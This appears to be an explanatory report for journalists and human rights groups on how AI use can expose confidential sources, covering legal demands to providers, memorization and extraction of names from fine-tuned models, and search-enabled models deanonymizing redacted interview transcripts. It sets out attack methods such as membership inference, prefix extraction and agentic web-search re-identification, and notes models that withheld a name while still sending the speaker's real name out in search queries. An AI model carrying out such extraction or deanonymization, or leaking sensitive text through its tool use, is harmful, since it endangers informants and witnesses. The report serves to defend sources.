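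The decision is encouraging because the plaintiffs asked the provider directly for one user's whole account and got nothing. But the user was representing himself and had used ChatGPT to draft court filings, which is different from storing a source's notes. A human rights group preparing a court case has a stronger claim to protection than a reporter working on a story, particularly if the group's lawyers choose the tool. Rakoff left open whether Claude could have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. The contract with the provider may also matter. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado judge barred the parties from putting confidential case material into consumer AI tools unless the provider had promised not to train on it or disclose it.

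### Who finds out about a demand

OpenAI promises to tell a user about a government demand before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar promise. A judge can forbid notice with a nondisclosure order, or gag order. A reporter whose prompts are demanded may then hear nothing until the order expires, too late to ask a court to stop the disclosure or to warn the source before it happens. Only the provider can object in time, and Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI has ever fought to lift such an order.

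Even timely notice of a warrant or subpoena goes to the investigator, who holds the account. The stallholder will hear about it only if the investigator tells her, and the investigator may no longer know how to reach her.

An agency can also have an account's data preserved while it seeks a warrant. OpenAI will keep the data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again, and may not tell the user. A log that OpenAI would have deleted after 30 days can therefore be kept for about six more months. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, while the requests it received for content covered eight.

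Private litigants face more obstacles. For US users, OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only if they are issued by or through certain California courts. It notifies users when legally possible and appropriate, and it may object if the litigant has not first sought the data from the opposing party. It also warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, phone number or IP address alone. An email address is more useful, so a reporter who signs up with the one printed under her articles makes her account easier to find. If the Stored Communications Act covers AI providers, it should also help, because courts have generally read it as barring providers from giving message contents to private litigants without the user's consent.

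### Demands from other countries

Foreign states that want data from a US provider have traditionally used mutual legal assistance treaties, asking the US government to obtain the data through American legal process. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by letting governments that sign an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have, send orders directly to American companies. The US government must first certify that the other country's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties, which should exclude governments that commit serious abuses, such as shooting people at checkpoints.

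OpenAI leaves itself more discretion. It may answer some foreign demands directly if they would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Its published counts do not show how often it does so.

The CLOUD Act also requires US providers to produce data they control even when it is stored abroad, so choosing a European data center does not by itself keep testimony from American police. OpenAI serves residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and it generally directs foreign agencies that want their data to use Irish legal process. Because this depends on where the user lives, it would cover a Berlin investigator even while she was working in Tbilisi, unlike the exception in the copyright case. A reporter in London is a customer of the US company. American agents might still serve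 the US company with a warrant for the Berlin investigator's prompts, and the outcome could depend on whether it controls the data that the Irish company holds.

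## Models fine-tuned on confidential records: what they memorize

Warrants and court orders reach testimony stored as text. If a provider or the organization trains a model on that text, parts of it may also end up in the model's weights. Suppose the human rights group has 300 interview transcripts and wants a model that knows the local place names and writes summaries in the group's own format. Fine-tuning an open model on the transcripts is a cheap way to do this, but the fine-tuned model may also be able to reveal who said what.

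### How a single record gets into the weights

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each token that came next in the training text. Suppose one transcript opens with the stallholder's occupation, the checkpoint and her name, Salma Deren. Before fine-tuning, the model might give "Deren" one chance in a million at that point. Other transcripts open the same way, so the model learns from them that a name comes next, but not which name. The training program can reduce the remaining error only by tying "Deren" to the words around it. After several passes through the file, the model might give "Deren" one chance in three.

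Extraction means getting the model to output such a detail, for instance by describing a stallholder at the northern checkpoint and letting the model fill in the name. Membership inference tests a record that the attacker already has or can guess, by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probability of similar text that wasn't in the training data. A much higher probability for the record suggests that the model was trained on it. If only four stallholders fit the description in a published report, the state could compare the four names this way. It would need the model's probabilities, which ordinary chat windows don't show, but anyone with a copy of the model can calculate them.

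Membership inference shows only whether a person's record was in the training data, but that is enough to expose the stallholder as an informant, because a file of witness statements contains only people who talked.

Both attacks work much better on fine-tuned models than on the large general models they start from. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that under careful testing most membership attacks on a model's original training data did no better than guessing. A model is typically trained only once on each text in that enormous dataset, but often several times on the small files used for fine-tuning.

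### Names in German hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model stores names it has no reason to learn. They used 26,306 discharge summaries and 2,553 pathology reports from a Munich university hospital, plus about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The models learned to write follow-up plans, fill in tumor records or classify documents. Names appeared in the input texts but never in the answers the models learned to give. The human rights group's summarizer would be similar if its training summaries left out the witnesses' names.

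To test for leakage, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens just before a name in a training record and checked whether it continued with that name. In an easier version of the attack, they added the name's first letter. They also counted outputs that matched any name in the dataset, even a different patient's. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the discharge summaries.

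| What the model produced | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct name | 1 | 0.8 |
| The correct name, given its first letter | 25 | 45.6 |
| Any name in the dataset | 1,940 | 1,562 |
| Any name in the dataset, given a first letter | 9,638 | 9,835 |

The hospital's records are private, so the untuned model had presumably never seen them, and its thousands of matches in the "before" column must be mostly guesses at common German names. Fine-tuning barely changed those totals. It raised the number of correct names when the model was given the first letter, but one run with 91 hits accounts for much of the increase, and the other four had between 29 and 36. The number of different names that the model got right did not rise (15 before, 14 on average after). In the synthetic financial texts, the share of correct answers rose from 10.0% to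 11.3%. In the pathology reports, the model produced no correct name before or after fine-tuning.

These effects are small, smaller than the paper's warnings suggest. But the fine-tuned model gave the correct names in the discharge summaries a much higher probability than the untuned model did, even where it did not output them. Membership inference relies on this kind of shift. Some of the shift may only mean that the model had learned how German doctors write, and a comparison with the untuned model cannot separate that from memorization.

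### How much repetition matters

Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variance in how often they could extract it from the model. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

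Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) controlled the repetition themselves in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They used emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that investigators had made public, and mixed 2,000 emails containing a phone number into 14,500 others. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. After fine-tuning models on this mix, they gave each model the text before a phone number and counted a success only if it produced every digit correctly.

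In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a similar test with email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 1 to 50 times among 75,000 other training examples. The table shows the share of these details that each attack recovered.

| Model and test | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B (Al Sahili and colleagues) | 44.8% | 94.4% | not tested | not tested |
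| Llama-3.2-1B (Al Sahili and colleagues) | 33.5% | 73.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Noor and colleagues) | almost none | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B (Noor and colleagues) | almost none | almost none | almost none | 7.7% |

Noor and colleagues confirmed that repetition increases memorization when everything else is held constant. They trained another model, Gemma-2-2B, on the same 50 details at different frequencies. The model reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. The hospital study doesn't contradict this, because in real records a frequent name is also a common name, or one that sits in a header, and these differences can hide the effect of repetition.

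The two rows for Llama-3.2-1B are harder to reconcile. A single copy exposed a third of the phone numbers in one experiment and almost none in the other. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the model may already have been trained on some of the numbers, and numbers in email signatures may also have appeared in the other 14,500 emails. The training recipes differed, and Noor and colleagues used several times as much other material. An organization therefore can't assume that a name is safe because only one transcript mentions it, or that its own model will leak at the rate found in someone else's experiment.

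The group can't rely on a single kind of test. In a wider set of runs by Noor and colleagues, a membership score distinguished training records from unseen ones more than 96% of the time for several models. The same score predicted which details an attacker could extract only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. If the group's technician tries to extract the stallholder's name and fails, the state might still be able to confirm that her transcript was in the file.

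Some of the risk can be predicted before training. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million short passages, in a single pass, then tested whether the model could complete each passage word for word from its first half. It could for 0.015% of general web text, about 4% of real users' chatbot conversations and 4.6% of Enron emails. Much of the memorized chat and email text was duplicated or followed a template. The researchers also built a classifier that ranks passages by risk using only the untuned model. For web text, the riskiest 1% contained over 90% of the passages the model later memorized, and removing the top-ranked passages cut memorization substantially with almost no loss of quality. For chats, the riskiest 20% contained just over half. Removing names from transcripts before fine-tuning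 is simpler, but it leaves the quasi-identifiers.

### Comparing two models trained on different halves

To measure what a model memorized, as opposed to what it learned, researchers need to know what it would have predicted without the record in question. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, get close to this with two models. They split the training records at random into two halves and train one model on each half in the same way. For a record in the first half, the model trained on that half is the target, and the other model is the reference. The score for each token is

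log(probability under the target) − log(probability under the reference).

The target reference advantage (TRA) is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the target and reference models give a token, averaged over the tokens of the sensitive detail. Suppose the target gives "Deren" a probability of one in three, and the reference, which has learned from other transcripts what local surnames look like, gives it one in 3,000. The ratio is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. A word that both models find equally likely scores zero. Anything the models could learn from either set of transcripts cancels out, including the format of a transcript and the name of a general whom dozens of witnesses mention.

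The researchers used this score and three others to study student essays with replacement names and contact details, invented job applications, and published medical cases with made-up patient codes added. For the applications and medical cases, they removed the document and tested whether the model could still produce the answer from memory when prompted with an applicant's name or a patient's code.

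Small datasets made memorization worse in every test. In one series with invented job applicants, long training on 20 applicants made their secret codes about 5,500 times as probable as unseen codes. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7. When there are fewer records, each has a larger share in the adjustments to the model, and there is less common material to learn. Extra passes over the data were not the main reason, because in most of the tests the small sets did not need more passes than the large ones. The group's 300 transcripts are therefore at the dangerous end of the range, as are the case files of most whistleblower channels.

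Long training had a similar effect. A model first learns what the records have in common, and if training continues, it starts to fit what is peculiar to each one. Developers usually detect this by measuring the model's error on texts held back from training, called the validation loss. Memorization kept rising after the validation loss reached its lowest point, then leveled off at about ten times as many passes through the records. Larger adjustments per step also increased memorization.

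The evidence conflicts on whether larger models memorize more, so a model small enough to fit on a laptop may still leak confidential records. Borkar and colleagues found that a model ten times larger memorized roughly two and a half to seven times as much, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they stopped training each model at its lowest validation loss.

### Why early stopping protects informants least

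Early stopping means keeping the version of the model with the lowest validation loss. Most developers already do this, and it prevents much memorization. But validation loss is an average that depends mostly on the ordinary parts of typical records.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed the problem with an extreme case. Most of their 2,000 training examples asked the model to find contact details in an applicant's file, which it could learn to do. Twenty asked instead for the applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that wasn't in the file, so the model could only memorize it. When they trained a model on those twenty examples alone, early stopping ended the training after one pass because there was nothing general to learn. When they used the full set, the validation loss kept improving for about ten passes as the model got better at finding contact details, and each pass repeated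 the twenty numbers. After training on the full set, the two models tested gave the numbers 66 and 15 times as much probability as after training on the twenty alone, although individual runs varied widely.

An informant's details resemble the favorite numbers because nobody can work out the stallholder's name, phone number or stall position from the rest of the transcript. If the group trains on 280 interviews about evictions and 20 about the shooting, the eviction interviews determine when training stops, and the validation loss can look good while the model memorizes details about the 20 witnesses with the most to fear. In the student essays, where contact details appear in ordinary prose, memorization rose from the start of training, not only after the best stopping point.

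The experiment used very small models. In a related test, the effect disappeared with models of one and eight billion parameters. Training stopped early because these models learned the ordinary task in one or two passes. An organization that fine-tunes a larger model may face less risk from this mechanism, provided its ordinary records are as easy to learn as invented job applications.

### The TRAP penalty

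Because the TRA score can be calculated for every token during training, it can also steer the training. The target reference advantage penalty (TRAP) adds a term to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

loss = −log(probability under the target) + w × max(0, TRA − ε).

The first term is the usual one, which rewards the model for predicting the token. The second term is zero until the target's advantage over the reference exceeds a threshold, ε. Above that threshold, a weight w of 1 cancels the push to make the token more probable, and a larger weight reverses it. Training continues as usual for the word "checkpoint", which the model can learn from either half of the transcripts. For "Deren", it stops once the target's advantage exceeds ε. Nobody has to mark the sensitive words beforehand, which is useful because people miss some.

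Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with more than a dozen alternatives, judging each by the worst of the four memorization scores. On essays and medical cases, TRAP removed most of the memorization while only slightly worsening the model's predictions, and a heavier penalty reduced memorization to the level of a model never trained on the records. Most standard remedies for overfitting hardly helped, and differential privacy reached the same level only by losing most of the improvement from fine-tuning. In the favorite-number test, TRAP brought memorization of the twenty secrets close to that level with almost no loss in prediction quality. LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, did about as well as TRAP on the essays, and combining the two did best there.

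TRAP gives no mathematical guarantee, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows about it and trains their own comparison models. Some of the tests involved only twenty secrets, too few to rank the best methods.

The reference model trains on its half without any penalty, so it may have memorized details about the witnesses in it, and a group that holds testimony has to destroy the model or guard it like the transcripts. The method also assumes that each person's details appear in only one half. If the stallholder gave two interviews and they land in different halves, both models learn her name, the difference between them shrinks, and the penalty may never apply. Splitting the file by person instead of by transcript would help, but relatives and neighbors may still name her in their own interviews.

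### Removing a name after training

Suppose the stallholder withdraws her consent a year later. The group can delete her recording, her transcript and her entries in the search index. It cannot simply delete her data from the model, because training spread the changes from her transcript over a great many weights that also handle grammar, place names and other people's interviews. The reliable solution is to go back to the original model, fine-tune it again without her transcript and destroy every copy of the old version. A group with 300 transcripts can manage that, but a company is unlikely to retrain its main model to remove one reporter's chat.

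Unlearning methods are meant to avoid retraining. Szep and colleagues tested UnDial, which trains the finished model a little further to make chosen names less probable, and preference training, which trains the model on pairs of texts to favor the one with the names masked. Before unlearning, the fine-tuned model produced an average of 45.6 correct names when given the first letter. UnDial reduced this to 29 and preference training to 31, and the best of the four methods tested reduced it by about 40%. The number of different names hardly fell. On a model with eight billion parameters, preference training reduced correct names from 48 to 3, but that was a single run.

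The researchers tested UnDial on different names from the ones they suppressed, so the results show whether the model became less likely to reveal names in general, not whether it can forget a particular witness. The method also needs a list of the names to suppress, and an adversary would want that list.

A model may retain a detail it no longer produces. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned Enron employees' email addresses and trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of them. Further training without the original records then raised the share of recoverable addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison, the share rose from 42% to 63%, while the same procedure produced no gain in a matching model that had never seen the addresses. The effect was much weaker after explicit unlearning and for random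 pairings. Work email addresses are usually based on names, but phone numbers aren't, so the stallholder's number might be harder to recover.

The attacker in that study needs a copy of the model to train, but the owner can cause a similar problem by accident. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes rewarding models for correct answers to 1,052 harmless factual questions and then testing how many Enron addresses they revealed. The test included 100 fictional employees to catch addresses that the models made up. A leakage test is therefore valid only for the version of the model tested, and the group would have to repeat it after every update.

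### Which uses of AI create this danger

The risk depends on whether anyone trains on the testimony, and on who can query the model afterwards.

If a reporter pastes the ministry source's notes into a consumer chatbot with the training setting left on, the notes may be used to train a model that the ministry can also use. Extraction is unlikely because the notes would be a tiny part of the training text. But if the reporter pastes them into twenty chats while redrafting the story, and the provider doesn't remove duplicates, the training text could contain twenty copies, which would make extraction more likely.

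The experiments found the most memorization when models were trained in several passes over a small number of records with sensitive details throughout. An organization that fine-tunes its own model creates these conditions. Fewer people can query such a model, but they may include people the informant needs protection from. If the factory technician's employer fine-tunes an internal assistant on past complaints, the managers named in those complaints may be among its users.

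Answering a prompt does not change a model's weights, so a hosted model whose provider is barred from training on customers' data does not create this danger, however sensitive the prompt. Neither does an unmodified model on the group's own computer. If the group mainly wants to ask questions about its archive, it can connect such a model to a search index, which puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Du and colleagues describe several attacks that extract text from such indexes, so the group still needs to limit access, but it can delete the stallholder's passages and be sure they are gone.

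Freedom of the Press Foundation's remark about the lack of meaningful real-world attacks concerns publicly available AI tools, and it fits the evidence on those tools fairly well. Researchers have extracted contact details from GPT-2 and from a commercial chatbot, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recount, but there is no public case of anyone finding an informant this way. The remark is less reassuring about an organization's own model, because few outsiders have had the chance to attack one and a state that succeeded would be very unlikely to announce it.

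However, most of the experiments give the attacker the exact words that precede the secret, which a real attacker often doesn't have. Someone who can break into the group's computers would also do better to take the transcripts, which are complete and need no guessing. The model becomes the easier target when it is shared more widely than the transcripts. A group that keeps its transcripts on an encrypted drive but sends the fine-tuned model to five partner organizations may also be giving them some of the witnesses' names.

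## The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts: anonymized speakers identified by AI

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. An AI model had interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The day after publication, a computer scientist at Northeastern University told Anthropic that AI models with web search could identify some of the scientists, as Li (2026) recounts in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*.

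The interviewer had assured people in the workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been free to leave out identifying information. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A human rights group that removes a witness's name before publishing her account relies on redaction to protect her, so the later tests on these transcripts matter more to the group than to Anthropic.

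### Three counts of identified speakers

Li used only the scientists' interviews, in which the interviewer had asked people to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. A model found 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in the match. Li checked the seven matches with the top rating by hand and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which have a single author, while others narrowed the speaker down to a paper's co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several cases, the speaker gave the decisive details only because the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions.

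*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The search agent named 11 people, but the researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. In the other 22 cases the agent refused or gave no name. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) then ran a similar attack on all 1,250 transcripts.

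| Study | Transcripts tried | Accepted matches | Share of those tried | Share of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | Everyone | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 people |

The first two studies used transcripts that looked searchable, so a quarter is the success rate for people who describe distinctive public work. The third includes office workers and freelancers whose descriptions fit thousands of people. The three rates are consistent, but a citation of any one should specify the group it covers.

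None of the matches is certain, because nobody asked the participants to confirm them. Wen and Li's first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of those only pointed to Anthropic's dataset online and three identified a business. To filter out lucky guesses, they ran the remaining cases up to four times and accepted a match if the same person came up at least three times, at least twice with high confidence. This test would accept a mistake that the model repeated and reject a correct name that it found only once, so the true number could be higher or lower than 43.

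### AgentDoxx: interviews with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li needed interviews whose speakers they already knew. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. One model collected facts from those pages, and another wrote a fictional interview about AI at work that included some of them. The researchers then removed people's names and any companies or works that would have identified the speaker. When thirty human evaluators tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing.

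The researchers explicitly told each model to identify the speaker. They let most of the models search the web up to ten times, but blocked results from the Reddit forum. The best five of fifteen model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Two of the five were open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

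Most failures happened during the search. When the speaker's name appeared in the search results, the models identified the speaker 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name in only 53.3% of interviews. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without web access, using only what they had learned in training. Taking down a web page about an informant therefore offers little protection once a model has trained on it.

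An adversary could largely rely on the models' own confidence ratings to tell the right names from the wrong ones. Without a way to do this, a 48% success rate would be of limited use. The models could suggest several people per interview, and for the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of all suggestions were correct. Among the suggestions rated "high" or "very high" confidence, 89% to 97% were correct.

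The accuracy of a given rating varies by model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a name "very high", it was right 97% of the time, but its "high" names were right only 44% of the time. DeepSeek's "very high" names fell from 99% correct to 55% when it lost web access. Someone who accepted such a model's names without checking them would accuse many innocent people. When a model had retrieved the right name but failed to choose it, it usually named another real person instead of naming no one.

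Success also depended heavily on the speaker's job. Counting only confident answers, the models identified an average of 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications are indexed online and together fit one person, while dozens of actors share the same film credits.

### How ordinary details add up

Suppose the human rights group publishes this part of the stallholder's testimony:

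> I sell onions by the northern checkpoint. On 3 March I opened late because my daughter had a vaccination. I saw the soldiers shoot both men.

It contains no name, address or phone number. The numbers in the table are invented, but the narrowing is typical.

| What the reader knows | People who still fit | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| An adult in the district | 12,000 | Anyone |
| Has a market stall | 200 | The town council, from its licenses |
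| Sells by the northern checkpoint | 20 | Anyone who visits the market |
| Was there on the morning of 3 March | 4 | Other stallholders; the phone company |
| Had a daughter vaccinated that morning | 1 | The clinic and the health ministry |

Privacy researchers call the people who still fit a description the anonymity set, and each quasi-identifier shrinks it. Removing the vaccination brings the set back to four stallholders, but a state that shoots people at checkpoints can question all four. Removing the place and the date brings it back to 200, but then readers can't tell from the report which shooting she saw.

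*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives a workplace example set at an invented paint company. An anonymous employee writes that the head of her group poured a toxin into a sink "after our group meeting". The word "our" shows that she is one of five people. If the company's key-card records show that only one of the five stayed behind, she is identified. The paper's safest rewording says that somebody poured a liquid into a container on some date, which is too vague to get anybody investigated.

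Redaction software mostly looks for direct identifiers and misses this kind of detail. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymization tools, found that once the tools had removed the easy direct identifiers, the remaining risk generally came from indirect ones. No tool did well when the text only implied the identifying facts. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's commercial tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts.

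### Masking, paraphrasing and false details

Wen and Li tested several defenses on 143 of their interviews, using twelve of the model configurations as attackers. They sampled only from interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the speaker, so the results show how much each defense helps identifiable people, not what share of all speakers would be identified.

| Defense | Share of text changed | Average attacker's success | Best attacker's success |
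|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Cutting passages that a trained model flags | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 0 | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The usual anonymization method is named-entity masking, in which software replaces the names of people, places and organizations with placeholders. For 85.3% of the interviews, at least one attacker still succeeded, because a job description combined with a project and a period of years can identify someone without containing a name. Paraphrasing the masked text left most of these combinations in place.

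False details worked better, and kept every attacker from identifying the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the reasoning models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the text, attributed this to transcription errors and identified the speaker anyway. A worse problem with using this method on testimony is that an investigator who changes the onion stall into a shoe stall has falsified evidence, and may have led the soldiers to a real shoe seller.

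A more promising approach for testimony is to learn from attacks which passages are dangerous and cut those. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model on records of what the attackers had searched for and found. Removing the flagged passages protected speakers about as well as inventing false details did, without adding anything untrue. But they trained and tested the model on interviews built around the same eight questions, and a witness's account of a shooting is very different from those interviews.

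People tend to reveal the most when they introduce themselves. In the fictional interviews, the first answer contained almost half of the personal details, and when models attacked the real ones, they often based their searches on the first exchange. An editor with little time should probably start with the first answer.

Instructing a model not to identify anyone (the last row of the table) had the largest average effect, but an adversary who runs the model will leave the instruction out. The instruction also worked unevenly across models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick still gave a name in 139 of 143 cases.

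Even models that obeyed often researched who the speaker was. Among the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after a search that had already found it, and 58% still described the speaker in some detail. In one case, two of the model's eight search queries contained the speaker's real name. This is a danger for well-intentioned organizations too, because if the investigator asks a search-enabled assistant to check the background to the stallholder's account, the assistant may send parts of it to a search company as queries.

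### AURA: masking and rewriting

The strongest published results for readable text come from AURA, a method described in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026). AURA finds risky details and rewords them in separate steps. First, a model with web search tries to identify the speaker, and AURA uses the findings to list the kinds of detail that could reveal who this person is. Another model then rewrites the transcript repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. Comparing the result with the original shows which passages had to change.

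AURA goes back to the original, blanks out only those passages and generates four sets of more general replacements. "Colliding plasma flows" might become "a topic in physics". Where possible, it discards versions that are still too specific, then picks the one that leaks least. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, up from 43 in the earlier count because they also accepted cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors. The table shows how many speakers each of three attacking models still identified. To measure how much content survived, the researchers paired facts about the speaker with things the speaker reported. "Content kept" is the share of these pairs in which a reader could still recover both items.

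| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities (Presidio) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One detailed request to a model | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One short request to a model | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| An earlier repeated-rewriting method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
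| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

Asking a chatbot to anonymize a transcript left 11 to 33 of the 53 speakers identifiable. The detailed request did worse than the short one because it also spelled out what to preserve. Sending a transcript to a hosted chatbot also puts the original testimony in a provider log. The study's differentially private rewrites left fewer speakers identifiable than AURA did only at settings that destroyed most of the content.

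AURA's figures are encouraging but imprecise, because they come from only 53 interviews. Seven identifications out of 53 are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 25%, and zero identifications with a rate as high as nearly 7%. Li and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger attacker might identify more speakers.

AURA's rewrites can also introduce false statements, as human raters judged had happened in about 13% of the rewritten passages they assessed. In one paraphrased example, a speaker who was close to finishing a doctorate became someone who had recently finished a research project. That change hardly matters in a survey about AI at work, but in testimony a similar error could turn "I heard the shots" into "I saw the shooting". Someone who knows the case therefore has to compare every changed passage with the original.

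The two Qwen models are open-weight, so in principle a human rights group could run AURA on its own machines. The experiment did not fully test this, because the Qwen models ran on a hosting service and the first step relied on another model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, searching the web. A group that repeated this step to learn which details could identify the stallholder would send the most identifying ones to a search company. A simpler version of AURA uses a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth. With the Qwen models, it left 3 to 12 of the 53 speakers identifiable, which is worse than the full version but still far better than masking names.

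### Informants with no online presence

All these tests involved people who had left traces online. The AgentDoxx speakers had publicly introduced themselves, and 128 of the 822 were journalists. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population. The stallholder may have no website, publications or social media profile. If so, no model will find anything about her by searching the web, and a stranger abroad who reads her testimony probably can't identify her.

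The people she fears can use more than the web. The state has the clinic's records and the phone company's data, and it can start with a list of four stallholders instead of the whole internet. None of these studies gave the attacker private records like these, but Lermen and colleagues measured how much a shorter list helps. They took people's LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. When the attack was set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found 55.2% of the people from a list of 89,000 candidates and 68.3% from a list of 1,000.

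Those accounts contained far more text than one interview, and the people behind them had once linked the two profiles publicly, so they may have been easier to find than most. In the main tests, the right person was also always on the list. In real investigations that may not be true, and then accuracy drops. Lermen and colleagues give the formula

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

Here π is the share of cases in which the speaker is on the list. In those cases, T is how often the attack names the right person and F is how often it names a wrong one. G is how often it names somebody when the speaker isn't on the list. Suppose T is 60% and both F and G are 5%. If the speaker is always on the list, 92% of the names are correct. If the speaker is on the list in only one case in ten, only 55% are correct, and almost half of the people the state arrests never talked to anyone. Publishing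 less about the stallholder protects her but may not protect the other three people on the list.

The factory technician's employer is better placed than the state to identify the technician because it knows that the complaint came from inside. Some employers apparently already use AI to find internal sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* summarizes a report, based on one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT that can read staff emails, Slack messages and internal documents. The system looks for files or channels that contain the leaked information and lists who had access. It is not known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The ministry source would face the same risk if his ministry had such a tool and the reporter's story quoted a document that only six people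 could open.

### Writing style

An informant who writes her own statement can also reveal her identity through her writing style. Until recently, identifying an author from style required writing samples from each possible author. A large model can now sometimes identify the author from a single text, because its training data included the author's other writing.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names. With no web access and no list of candidates, the model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Across the tests, when it reported at least 25% confidence, it was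 right 87% of the time. The model may have used the reviews' subject matter as well as their style, since specialists review papers in their own field.

In the same study, however, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors and fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know. The journalist Kelsey Piper had noticed the same pattern in April 2026. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she writes that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft but could not identify friends who had published little. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its writers was also identified from part of his 2019 book, a weaker test because the model may have trained on it.

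When trying to identify one of Piper's friends, Claude guessed two other people from the same private chat group. If this happens more widely, a model could reveal an informant's circle without identifying the informant. One reader suggested that the model may have favored Piper's name for other reasons, and a few guesses aren't enough to tell.

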